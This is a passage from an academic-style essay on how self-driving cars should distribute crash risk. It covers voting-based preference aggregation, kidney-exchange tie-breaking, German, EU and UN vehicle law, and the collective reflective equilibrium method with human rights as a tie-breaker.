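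They may not match well, because visitors answered only about 14 questions on average, very few for estimating 23 coefficients. In the group's simulations with 20 features, 30 answers per voter were enough to find the right winner 74.6% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 88.2%. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 may be too few, and point to later work by Kim and co-authors that improved predictions. That work assumed that voters have something in common, so each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's coefficients.

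The choice of features is a more basic limitation. The models include gender and profession, although most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted cars to ignore gender and status when given the option. The models leave out probabilities and degrees of harm, so the system can't represent the difference between P and Q. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) also points out that the website was originally meant to describe people's preferences, whereas the voting system uses them to make decisions, a change that Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge.

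*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) examines which voting rules suit this approach, whose possible uses include kidney exchange and helping judges. Lee and co-authors, including Noothigattu, applied the approach at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models of their preferences predicted about 90% of their choices. These voters knew the work and would be affected by the results, which is much less true of visitors to a website about hypothetical crashes.

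### Choosing among kidney matchings

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but is not medically compatible. A kidney exchange lets these patient-donor pairs trade, so that each donor gives a kidney to another pair's patient. Because a donor can give only one kidney, some trades rule out others. Software searches for the set of trades, called a matching, that gives the most patients a kidney. If several matchings tie, technical details of the software determine which patients miss out.

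Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgments to make that choice. They first asked 100 people recruited online which characteristics should and should not affect who gets a kidney. Age had the most support, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. The question gave age as an example, which probably increased its lead.

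Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank was chosen in 94.0% of comparisons, and the old patient who drank heavily and had cancer in remission was chosen in 6.4%. A choice model converted the answers into scores, from 1 for the most favoured patient to about 0.003 for the least.

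The software first runs without the scores to find the largest possible number of transplants. It then runs again, considering only matchings that reach this number, and chooses the one with the highest total score. Public judgments therefore affect only the choice among matchings of maximum size. In one example, the software can help either three patients or two, and it always helps the three, whoever they are.

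Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years each, with and without the scores. About 61.7% of pairs found a match either way. The method did not guarantee equal match rates, because the choice of patients on one day affects who is still waiting on the next. But the scores greatly changed who received a kidney. Every type of patient had roughly a 62% chance of a match without the scores, while the most favoured type found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured with them. Nearly all of the change affected pairs that were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB.

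They then replaced the scores with new ones that kept the same order but ranged only from 1 to 0.993. The results hardly changed, so the order of the patients mattered much more than the size of the gaps between their scores.

The gaps would matter a lot if the software could weigh scores against the number of transplants. On the original scale, one patient of the most favoured type outweighs 360 of the least favoured, while on the new scale any two patients outweigh any one. The survey can't show which scale is better, because participants only chose between one patient and another. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if 90% of people would save a young patient before an old one, it doesn't follow that they value the young patient nine times as much. For a similar reason, Freedman and colleagues refuse to use the scores to compare different numbers of patients.

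This is why breaking ties between matchings is easier to defend than setting a weight between equality and total risk. Breaking ties requires only people's order of preference, which simple comparisons can reveal, while setting a weight requires an exchange rate between two principles, and a small error in that rate can change who is in danger. People who disagree about which patients deserve priority can still agree that more transplants are better than fewer, and this agreement limits the harm a bad ranking could do. With P and Q, people disagree about the principle that would have to set the limit.

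Even so, the matchings are equally good only in how many patients they help. The scores made patients' chances much less equal without producing any more transplants, so anyone who cares about equal chances has a good reason to prefer a lottery among the largest matchings. The patients with the lowest scores also have reason to complain. Freedman and colleagues take no position on whether such priorities are justified, but they say a real exchange should involve patients, donors and medical staff in setting them.

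A car could use the same method by finding the lowest total risk and letting public preferences choose among the manoeuvres that achieve it. Matchings can easily tie because transplants come in whole numbers, but two manoeuvres will almost never have exactly the same total risk. Designers would have to treat totals within some margin of each other as tied. With a margin of 0.01, P and Q are not tied, and the car chooses Q because Q's total is 0.04 lower. With a margin of 0.05, they are tied, and a public preference for equality can make the car choose P. Somebody still has to set the margin, and that choice decides between Anna and Ben just as the weight did.

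## What the law decides and what it leaves open

European law already settles some questions about whom a self-driving car may endanger. A car may not favour people because of their age or sex, and it must protect human life before property. On some roads it may swerve across a lane marking only if that is at least as safe as braking. But the German, EU and UN rules now in force do not specify how to weigh equalising risk against minimising total risk, the conflict that Poszler and colleagues wanted the law to help resolve.

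### Reasons a car may not act on

In 2021 Germany added rules for driverless cars to its Road Traffic Act. Section 1e requires such a car to have an accident-avoidance system. If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system may not apply any "further weighting" by personal characteristics. This ban is still in the official text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), which includes amendments up to 12 May 2026.

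Hölzer uses an unofficial English translation in which the ban applies to unavoidable "harm" to human life, but the German word is *Gefährdung*, which means endangerment. This matters because a car normally chooses between chances of a collision and seldom between certain deaths. Under the German wording, the ban covers choices like the one at Anna and Ben's junction, even though both may get through unhurt.

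The EU has a similar rule in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Annex II forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" when a risk to life is unavoidable. A March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, changed some definitions and testing rules and added requirements for automated parking, but did not change Annex II.

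The same annex states that a car's strategy for avoiding collisions "should" take account of how vulnerable road users are. This is hard to reconcile with the ban. An 80-year-old pedestrian is more likely than a 30-year-old to die in the same collision, so a car underestimates her risk unless it uses her age, which is a personal characteristic. The two provisions are consistent if vulnerability refers only to the type of road user, as it does in the five-step model. The Commission probably intended this meaning, but the annex doesn't define the term.

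The EU regulation also forbids a car from prioritizing the protection of its passengers over that of people outside it. Germany adopted a similar provision by decree in 2022. Lawyers call it the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Both provisions allow a car to count everyone equally, since neither requires it to put outsiders first.

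Because these rules forbid certain reasons for acting, a single manoeuvre rarely shows whether a car has broken them. Suppose Anna is the passenger and Ben is a pedestrian, with the same risks as before (0.10 each under P, 0.01 for her and 0.15 for him under Q). A car that adds up the two risks chooses Q, which totals 0.16 against 0.20 for P. A car that illegally counts its passenger's risk twice also chooses Q, which then totals 0.17 against 0.30 for P. An inspector could tell the cars apart by swapping the two people's risks. If Anna faces the 0.15 risk under Q and Ben the 0.01, the first car still chooses Q, but the second switches to P, because Q now totals 0.31 and P still totals 0.30.

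### Life, property and traffic rules

When a driverless car cannot avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, German law requires it to take into account how important each is, with human life as the highest priority. Few people would object to a car hitting a parked van to avoid a pedestrian.

The ranking is harder to apply when the danger to life is tiny. Goodall cites $9.4 million as the U.S. government's value for preventing a death, which would value a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody at $9.40. A car that used this figure would accept that chance to avoid wrecking a parked car worth $30,000, while a car that gave life strict priority would wreck the parked car. The Act's wording supports strict priority, although a court might well decide that some dangers are too small to count.

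Ordinary traffic law settles many cases without any such ranking, because the Act requires driverless cars to follow the same traffic rules as drivers. In Germany, a driver overtaking a cyclist must leave at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. If an oncoming van leaves too little room, the car has to wait, whatever weight its designers gave to equality. If there is room to spare, the car still has to decide how to divide it between the cyclist and the van.

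The Act also lets a human decide in some cases. If a car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must stop in the safest place it can find. It then suggests possible manoeuvres to a person called the Technical Supervision, who can approve one of them. The car must refuse a manoeuvre from this person if it would endanger anyone. This procedure is a sensible way to get around a broken-down lorry, but it is too slow when the car is about to hit somebody.

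### When a car may swerve

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the most detailed conditions on emergency manoeuvres. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h while a driver remains available to take over. These systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic.

Under this regulation, a collision risk is imminent if the car can't avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes about 130 metres, so a stationary obstacle closer than that creates an imminent risk. The car must then brake, as hard as it can if necessary, and may also steer away.

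Paragraph 5.3.5 adds conditions for steering across a lane marking. The car needs enough information about what is in front of, beside and behind it. It must not cause a collision with anyone in its predicted path, or force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably. Crossing the line must also be "at least as safe to the vehicle occupants and other road users" as avoiding the danger by braking.

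The paragraph does not specify whether that last condition requires swerving to be at least as safe as braking for each person or for everyone taken together. On the first reading, the car may never swerve in a way that makes anyone worse off than braking would. On the second, one driver may end up worse off as long as the others gain at least as much, which is the total-risk principle with braking as the starting point.

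It has probably not changed since. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), which tracks the regulation, lists amendments up to June 2025, and none of its summaries mentions evasive lane crossing. The latest amendment covers planned lane changes and what happens when the driver restarts the engine.

### One life against several

None of these rules directly settles whether a car may endanger one person to protect five. In 2016, Germany's transport ministry put that question to an ethics commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The commission's 2017 report became the basis of the new sections of the Act.

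The commission's ninth rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It also forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing others who are not involved. The members could not agree on how these statements fit together.

Part of their reasoning came from a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overturned a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that hijackers were about to use as a weapon. The court held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere instruments for saving other people, which violates the human dignity that the constitution protects. Applied to cars, this would forbid a car from killing one person to save five.

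But the commission also pointed out that when engineers program a car, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the program reduces every road user's risk "in equal measure", it was in everyone's interest beforehand, including those it later harms. Q meets this condition for Anna and Ben if they take turns equally in the exposed position, because it lowers the average risk for each of them from 0.10 to 0.08. If Ben is in that position on 60% of their trips, his average falls to 0.094 and Anna's to 0.066. Both still gain, but not equally, so the commission's argument no longer clearly covers them. The argument fails completely for a cyclist who is in the exposed position on every trip.

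The commission refused to conclude that lives may be offset against each other in an emergency, but it allowed a possible exception for cases where several people are already in immediate danger. If a car is heading for three people and can steer so that it hits only one or two of them, doing so might be permissible. The commission acknowledged in its report that the experts disagreed about this.

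The aircraft judgment is a poor guide to P and Q. Anyone who shoots down an airliner knows that the passengers will die, whereas a car that chooses Q usually harms nobody. Road users also share the danger and the benefits of traffic, and most of them could find themselves in either the larger or the smaller group. This weakens but doesn't remove the objection that the car uses the smaller group as a mere instrument. Over millions of trips, a rule that favours Q will kill some people in Ben's position, and its designers can predict this without knowing who the victims will be.

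Criminal law has older examples of such cases. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can't stop and can only steer towards one person or another, and he concluded that the law should certainly not punish the driver. He was asking whether to blame an individual afterwards for a split-second decision, whereas a car's designers decide months in advance for every car they sell. The ethics commission also noted this difference and warned against turning verdicts about individual drivers into programming.

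The German parliament left the dispute out of the Act, which neither forbids offsetting lives nor requires a car to save the greater number. The Act also omits the commission's rule about uninvolved people. As long as a car is designed to reduce harm and complies with the bans, its manufacturer can decide how the number of people at risk affects what the car does.

The European Convention on Human Rights does not settle the conflict, although Paulo and Kirchmair propose human rights as a tie-breaker. Article 2 obliges states to protect life, which is a reason to save the larger group. But a state that required cars to do so would also be responsible for deaths in the smaller group. The closest precedent is probably the Finogenov case, about Russian forces' use of a potentially lethal gas to end a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of the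 gas partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. But the gas was meant to save the same people it endangered, whereas a car that swerves towards a bystander endangers that person to save others.

### P and Q under these rules

The table shows what each rule implies for Anna and Ben.

| Rule | Effect on the choice between P and Q |
|---|---|
| No weighting by personal characteristics (Germany, EU) | Allows both |
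| No lower protection for people outside the car (Germany, EU) | Allows both |
| Human life before property (Germany) | Does not apply |
| Reduce harm (Germany) or minimise risks (EU) | Favours Q if the car adds up the risks |
| Take account of vulnerability (EU) | Depends on the factor the designers choose |
| Cross a lane only if that is as safe as braking (UN) | Depends on which manoeuvre is braking |

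The duty to reduce harm comes closest to settling the conflict. The German Act requires a system designed to avoid and reduce harm, and the EU regulation requires cars to minimise risks to occupants and other road users. Q has the lower total risk, so the law favours it if these phrases refer to the sum of everyone's risks. But they could also refer to each person's risk, and no manoeuvre gives both Anna and Ben their lowest risk. If a court held that the sum counts, minimising total risk would take priority. Equality could then matter only between manoeuvres with the same total, as Berkey recommends.

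The provision on vulnerability could reverse that result. If Anna is the passenger and Ben is a pedestrian, the five-step model multiplies Anna's risk by 0.5 and leaves Ben's unchanged. The total risk is then 0.150 for P and 0.155 for Q, so even a car that minimizes only total risk chooses P. If the factor for passengers is 0.6, Q has the lower total, at 0.156 compared with 0.160 for P. The EU regulation doesn't specify a factor. Designers could also argue that they don't need one, because their estimate of Ben's risk already reflects how badly a collision would hurt him.

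To apply the UN rule, we have to put Anna and Ben in separate cars on a motorway. If braking produces P and swerving into the next lane produces Q, swerving makes Ben less safe but lowers the total risk. The car must brake if each person's safety counts separately, and may swerve if only the total counts. If braking produces Q and swerving produces P, swerving is worse for Anna and worse in total, so the car must brake on either reading. The regulation can therefore lead to equal risk in the first case and lowest total risk in the second, only because braking produces a different outcome in each.

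### Safe enough overall

Regulators mostly assess how dangerous a vehicle is overall. The EU regulation requires a vehicle to be free of "unreasonable safety risks" compared with similar transport, and lets the manufacturer define the criteria for showing this. A footnote suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible standard. For a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, that is about one death every 100 days. Because this standard counts only total deaths, the fleet would meet it even if everyone killed was a cyclist.

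The newest UN rules use a similar test. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must present a safety case, a documented argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The forum also considered a parallel set of global technical rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the proposal as requiring virtual, track and road tests, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use.

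The new regulation was not yet binding in early October 2026, because countries have six months after formal notification to object. Once it takes effect, the same car should be easier to sell in many countries. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists preventing "fragmented national approaches" as one of the regulation's purposes. But a limit on unreasonable risk doesn't by itself determine how a car should divide the remaining risks.

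Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The government called for evidence on them in 2025 and said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. These aims do not decide between P and Q, because a fleet could be safer than human drivers and reduce deaths overall under either choice. Any rule about sharing risk would therefore have to come from the principles themselves.

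An expert group appointed by the European Commission gave more attention to who bears the risk. In its 2020 report, it declined to prescribe an answer to every dilemma and called for public involvement. It also warned that switching a car from ordinary risk management to a special procedure for dilemmas might be difficult, which is a problem for the hazard mode in the five-step model. The group recommended judging a car's behaviour in unavoidable crashes as part of how it distributes risk all the time, with the aims of improving road safety and making categories of road user more equal. These aims resemble the total-risk and equality principles, but the group did not say how to weigh them against each other. Equality between categories also would not protect Ben if he is a cyclist who faces much more danger than other cyclists.

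### Laws that software can follow

A human driver told to "reduce harm" uses judgment to fill in the details, but an engineer has to turn those words into numbers. Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair build on this difference in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, Not to Humans* (2025), where they find a tension between German and European law and the way an automated car chooses its path. Hölzer quotes them as saying that thorough testing would require "a precise definition of what constitutes ethically acceptable behavior".

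Setting a weight in law would not be precise enough, because the same weight can lead to different choices depending on whether the formula uses plain sums or averages. Parliament would also have to define whose risk counts, how to estimate harm and what to do when it is unclear from the sensors how many people are present. Paulo and Kirchmair want rules specific enough to restrain companies but loose enough to let engineers find the best technical solution. Fixing more of the formula would give engineers less room and make the law go out of date sooner.

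Regulators do sometimes set such numbers. Under UN Regulation 157, a car making an ordinary lane change may not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3.0 metres per second squared. If the car is changing lanes to reach a safe stopping place because its driver has not responded or something has failed, it must aim to keep that braking to no more than 3.7. The regulation thus lets a car impose more on other drivers when its need is greater. Regulators could take a similar approach to P and Q by publishing test scenes with the risks already calculated and requiring the car to choose a particular manoeuvre in each, leaving the formula to the engineers.

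### Braking as the default

Hölzer proposes the simpler rule that a car facing a crash should brake rather than swerve. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, but he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate and says the views are his own.

Hölzer's main argument is that swerving adds dangers the car can't predict. Other drivers may react in unexpected ways, and a car that leaves the road may roll over or hit something its sensors missed. He thinks the German Act leads to much the same result as UN Regulation 157, because a car can only choose the less harmful manoeuvre if it can foresee the outcomes well enough. The Act covers driverless cars and the Regulation covers cars with a driver on standby, but he thinks this difference doesn't matter in the last moments before a crash, when asking the driver to take over is useless.

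He adds that real dilemmas would mostly arise because somebody had broken a traffic rule. It seems unfair to spare the people who caused the danger by swerving into someone who was obeying the law. Many people might agree with the result, since inaction was the most popular of the impartial rules that Paulo and colleagues tested.

Hölzer limits the proposal to the period before cars can manage these uncertainties. Even now, a car that detects an empty lane beside it may be able to avoid a crash without endangering anyone, and a strict ban on swerving would cause needless deaths. Braking also distributes risk, because it leaves the danger with whoever is in front of the car, and a sudden stop can endanger the people behind. If five people are in the car's path and one is beside it, the default protects the one, although most survey respondents would protect the five.

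The UN conditions are also a weak precedent for city streets, because they apply only where there are no pedestrians or cyclists. A braking rule, like Davnall's argument for braking in a straight line, covers only emergencies, so it doesn't settle how closely a car should pass a cyclist. Hölzer himself warns that a fall in total crashes can hide a shift of danger from passengers to vulnerable road users.

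### Does the law have the authority to decide?

The best reason to let law settle the conflict between P and Q is that people can challenge a law in public. Germany's rules went through a published report, a draft act and a parliamentary vote. Cyclists could object at each stage, and can vote against the politicians responsible. Survey respondents don't have to explain their answers or take responsibility for them.

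A law also applies to every car. Without one, each manufacturer could choose its own weighting, and Ben's risk would depend on which company's car he met. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to favour the passenger, who is their customer, over the pedestrian.

The German Act makes it possible to hold someone responsible. A manufacturer must make a binding declaration that its car meets the requirements, and a federal authority decides whether to approve it. The car's keeper must store data about accidents and near-accidents, and people involved in a legal claim can ask for the data they need. The data listed in the Act include position, speed, acceleration and software version, but not the car's risk estimates or the manoeuvres it rejected. An injured cyclist might therefore be able to find out where the car went but not to prove that it prioritised its passenger's safety.

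The democratic argument is weaker for the more technical rules. The European Commission adopted its ban on weighting by personal characteristics as an implementing regulation, which does not need a vote in the European Parliament. At the UN, 37 of the 59 parties applying Regulation 157 were present for the vote on its June 2025 amendment, and all 37 voted in favour. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* says the forum brings together dozens of countries, carmakers and technology companies. These bodies follow public procedures, but an ordinary cyclist has little chance of influencing them. This is a problem for anyone who wants law to settle the conflict between P and Q, because such bodies are the most likely to write a rule precise enough to do it.

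The law's authority can't settle a conflict when the law has no rule for it. The German parliament's silence could be read as a deliberate decision to leave the choice to manufacturers. But parliament legislated after its own experts had failed to agree, so it may have been avoiding the question. If so, a manufacturer is allowed to choose Q but can't point to the law when Ben asks why it did.

Laws also differ from place to place. Most German legal scholars think human dignity strictly forbids offsetting lives. In Austria, Iris Eisenberger has argued for the same conclusion, but other lawyers disagree, and the Austrian constitution contains no explicit guarantee of dignity. Arizona's 2021 law requires driverless cars to obey traffic law and reduce the risk of a crash if their system fails, but has no provision on dilemmas. Some variation seems acceptable, since countries already set different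 speed limits and few people think this violates anyone's rights. It would be much harder to defend rules that gave cyclists' lives less weight than passengers' in some countries but not in others.

A fair procedure can also produce an unjust law. Drivers outnumber regular cyclists in many countries, and could vote for a law requiring cars to protect their occupants first. Every car would then apply the same rule, which would give every cyclist the same reason to complain. Manufacturers would have to obey the law because parliament passed it, but its passage would not show that the cyclists were wrong.

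The choice between P and Q is a better case for legal authority, because there are serious reasons for either option and the car has to take one of them. If parliament chose Q after a public debate, Ben could think the decision mistaken and still accept that parliament was entitled to make it. He would have no such reason to accept a law that doubled his risk because he was old or poor. Before we use the law to choose between options, we therefore have to judge which ones are morally acceptable, and we cannot settle that by a parliamentary vote.

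## Combining public attitudes, moral theory and law

One way to judge which options are morally acceptable is to check public attitudes against several moral theories. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose a procedure for this in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* and try it on the Moral Machine's results. They think copying the majority would build popular prejudices into cars, while ignoring the public would leave the choice to philosophers, who disagree with one another and rely on their own intuitions.

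CREP takes its name from reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls outlined in 1951. Someone who uses that method compares their judgments about particular cases with general principles, and revises whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. CREP starts from the public's judgments instead of one person's. It also leaves the theories as they are, because its goal is a defensible policy rather than a single correct theory.

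### From survey answers to a policy

Researchers first collect public attitudes, mainly through large surveys. Citizens' juries, small groups of ordinary people who discuss an issue at length, can help explain the survey answers and identify the principles behind them.

The researchers then screen the answers, a step Savulescu and colleagues call "laundering". They discard preferences that change with a person's mood, the order of the questions or irrelevant details of wording. They also check that respondents understood the choice, had time to think and resemble the whole population. Krügel and Uhl's German results would need this screening, because the answers depended on which side the fuller car was on.

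Screening also covers differences between what people say and what they do. In surveys that Savulescu and colleagues cite, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive that diagnosis do so. Savulescu and colleagues suggest measuring these differences in small studies and using the results to correct large surveys. With cars, this correction could make things worse, so deciding which of two conflicting answers to keep requires a moral judgment. Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but correcting that view to match what they would buy would produce cars that favor their passengers more. Savulescu and colleagues oppose letting buyers choose the ethics of their own cars because people tend to free-ride on the sacrifices of others.

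Screening can remove good judgments as well as bad ones. Rawls wanted to start from judgments that people make with confidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes an objection to this from Raz and Knight. Its example is a person with far-right commitments who still feels some pull towards equality and liberty. Counting only this person's confident views would exclude the ones that might have corrected the rest. CREP screens for bias rather than confidence, but it faces a similar danger, because changes of wording can shift a hesitant sense of fairness and leave a firm prejudice in place.

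The next step should catch such prejudices. A group that may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and members of the public compares the remaining preferences with moral theories. It could choose the theories most people believe or the ones philosophers take most seriously. Savulescu and colleagues lean towards the second option, but would not give great weight to a theory that bears no relation to what the public thinks. A preference has more support the more theories it is consistent with. The group dismisses any preference that conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is. It also dismisses any policy that has neither public support nor the support of most theories. Its recommendation then goes through the ordinary democratic process.

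Public attitudes therefore count for little where the moral theories agree in rejecting them, and for much more where moral disagreement is reasonable. Savulescu and colleagues give two reasons for letting them count at all. An intuition shared across cultures has some claim to be right, unless it turns out to come from bias. And in a democracy, public support counts in favour of a policy. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* similarly gives some weight to widespread and robust judgments, but allows other reasons to outweigh them.

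In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026) argue that CREP can give a policy more legitimacy than a referendum because it takes in people's reasons and the conditions they attach to their answers. But voters in a referendum know the counting rules beforehand, whereas in CREP a fairly small group decides what the evidence supports. Tsiakiri and colleagues consider this unavoidable when the subject is technical.

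### Number, age and status

Savulescu and colleagues compare the public preferences collected by the Moral Machine with three moral theories. Utilitarianism favours the outcome with the most well-being. Contractualism, in their simplified version, favours what people would choose if they didn't know which person in the crash they would be. The Kantian view is roughly that nobody's rights may be traded for the good of others.

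Utilitarianism and contractualism agree with the public that a car should save the larger group. A strict egalitarian reading of the Kantian view would require a coin toss to decide between saving one person and saving five. In a survey about intensive care, 107 of 109 people chose to save the five, and two chose the coin toss. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that there is a strong case for letting the preference for saving more people shape policy.

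The agreement between utilitarianism and contractualism is weaker evidence than it looks, because this version of contractualism repeats the utilitarian calculation. Someone who could be any of the six people has a five-in-six chance of living if the car saves the five, and a one-in-six chance if it saves the one. Choosing the better chance is equivalent to minimising expected deaths. Rawls refused to let people choose on such odds, and his theory leads instead to the worst-off principle, which favours neither side here. Anyone who counts how many theories agree needs to check that they do not rest on the same argument.

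Utilitarianism favours saving the young because they have more life ahead of them. Savulescu and colleagues think contractualism does too, at least when the age difference is large. They suggest that a car might save a 10-year-old before an 80-year-old, but toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. The Kantian view and the German ethics commission both forbid choosing by age. Savulescu and colleagues leave the matter for further deliberation and research.

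CREP requires preferences that hold up when researchers change the presentation. The age preference did not, so it probably should not have passed CREP's screening. CREP's proponents accept the Moral Machine's data as robust because people who read the dilemmas answered like people who saw pictures, and because no demographic factor examined, such as income or religion, reversed a preference. But Bigman and Gray had already found that most people want cars to treat young and old equally when the survey lets them say so.

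None of the three theories supports choosing victims by sex, so CREP rejects that preference no matter how many people hold it. Savulescu and colleagues don't rule on social status, but under their steps we can probably drop it at the screening stage, since most people reject it when given the option of treating everyone equally. Dropping it there avoids a possible disagreement among the theories, because a utilitarian could well argue for sparing a surgeon who will save other lives.

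A public preference can match a moral theory because of a mistaken assumption. In surveys on intensive care, people gave priority to patients without disabilities even when the disability was mild. A utilitarian might agree only if disabled people had much lower well-being, but many of them report high satisfaction with their lives. Savulescu and colleagues therefore want better data before drawing a conclusion.

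### Human rights as a tie-breaker

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, add human rights as a tie-breaker for cases in which CREP gives no clear result. They argue that this should meet little opposition because human rights express a long-standing international agreement on fundamental values. If a survey covers only one region, they would use that region's human rights law.

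Paulo and Kirchmair use the example of age, which Hölzer describes in his review of the book. Public preferences are divided, because Bigman and Gray's surveys conflict with the Moral Machine results. Moral theories also disagree, since Kantian ethics forbids distinctions by personal features and utilitarianism favours younger people. But human rights include a right to equality and a duty not to discriminate, and most jurisdictions ban age discrimination, so Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that cars should ignore age. Their conclusion rules out the possibility, left open by Savulescu and colleagues, that a large age difference might count.

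The law on age is less clear than the example suggests. Savulescu writes in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* that during the COVID-19 pandemic, some people in Britain thought age limits for access to ventilators would break discrimination law, but others disputed this. Many countries also set age limits for driving, voting and pensions. The claim that age must not matter in a car crash therefore still needs an argument.

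As a tie-breaker, human rights would also be consulted only when the result was unclear. Suppose 90% of people wanted cars to save children first, even with an equality option, and utilitarians and contractualists agreed. The result would be clear, so nobody would consult human rights, even though the policy would still discriminate by age. Human rights could prevent this only if they served as a veto on every result. Hölzer welcomes the proposal partly because he thinks human rights would act as a gatekeeper, but that would make them a veto, which doesn't have to pick a winner as a tie-breaker does.

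### Does the extra step help?

Hölzer supports the proposal overall but sees three weaknesses in the method. One is that human rights may repeat a moral argument that CREP has already counted. In the age example, Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features, and so does the right to non-discrimination. A utilitarian who was not convinced by the Kantian argument has no reason to accept it restated as a human right.

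Paulo and Kirchmair could reply that a human right gives a different kind of reason. A utilitarian may still think it better to save the child, but accept that states have agreed on a public rule and that carmakers should obey it. Hölzer grants that appealing to human rights may strengthen the conclusion's legal authority. The reply works if the tie-breaker is meant to produce a rule that people have reason to accept. It doesn't show that ignoring age is morally right, and its force depends on how far people accept human rights. Hölzer points out that countries that have ratified the same treaties may interpret and apply them differently.

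His second objection is that human rights can rule out some policies without selecting one of the rest. Even in the age example, a car that ignores age could either stay on course or choose at random. Public preferences could be used to choose among the remaining policies, and the 2025 survey by Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman suggests that people would favour staying on course. Human rights would then limit the public's choice to impartial rules, where a mistaken majority could do less harm.

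The third objection, from Hölzer, is that Paulo and Kirchmair leave largely unspecified how to balance public preferences against moral theories. They say that a policy has more support the more it reflects public preferences and the more it coheres with moral theories, and Hölzer worries that they merely add the two together. Suppose 80% of the public and one theory out of three support policy A, while 45% of the public and two theories out of three support policy B. If the public and the theories count equally, A wins by 1.13 to 1.12. If the theories count for 55% of the total and the public for 45%, B wins. A method for choosing weights therefore depends on how the public is weighted against the theories, and neither the public nor the theories settle that.

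Savulescu's 2025 article contains the beginnings of a reply, which is to apply the considerations in order instead of adding them together. He and Dominic Wilkinson did this for the allocation of ventilators. Doctors first consider how much a ventilator would improve each patient's chance of survival and how long the patient would need it. Treating ten patients with an 80% chance saves eight, compared with two if the chance is 20%. Choosing patients who need two weeks on a ventilator over those who need six saves three times as many. If there are still too few ventilators, doctors move on to a further stage, which could be a lottery or a comparison of the length and quality of the lives they could save. Savulescu and Wilkinson made saving the most people the compulsory first stage because they judged it the least controversial value.

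Applying the stages in a fixed order removes the need for an exchange rate and lets critics identify exactly which stage they object to. But it lets the smallest difference at the first stage override all the later ones. The public seems to want more flexibility. In Savulescu's surveys, many more people chose a coin toss when the patients were almost alike, with chances of survival such as 49% and 51%. To allow for this, someone would have to set a margin within which patients count as almost alike, as with near-ties in total risk.

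Savulescu concedes that it is "not exactly clear" how to decide which should give way when a theory and an intuition conflict. He also says that he and Wilkinson did not try to reconcile theories with public values when they drew up the ventilator procedure. Hölzer's third objection therefore still stands, though researchers may yet answer it. Bauer (2026), in *Job*, advertises a research post in a national programme in Singapore named after collective reflective equilibrium.

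### Deleting what the law forbids

Engineers also have ways to give preferences a limited role. In a 2017 study, Sütfeld and colleagues had people steer a car in virtual reality and choose which of two obstacles (objects, animals or people) to hit. They then fitted a choice model that gave each kind of obstacle a value.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling objected that split-second reactions in a collision can't determine what a car ought to do. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, reply that participants who had four seconds to decide were surprisingly consistent, and that they don't want cars to copy people unreflectively. Designers can see the effect of each factor in the model, so they could change that effect, or remove it to comply with the law or a moral theory. The group describes this step but does not carry it out.

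Suppose a model fitted to people's choices assigns a penalty of 1 for each person the car hits, plus 1.5 if that person is a child. If the car must hit either one child or two adults, the penalties are 2.5 and 2, so it hits the adults. If the designers remove the age factor, the penalties become 1 and 2, so it hits the child. Between one child and one adult, the penalties are now equal, so the car needs a default such as staying on course.

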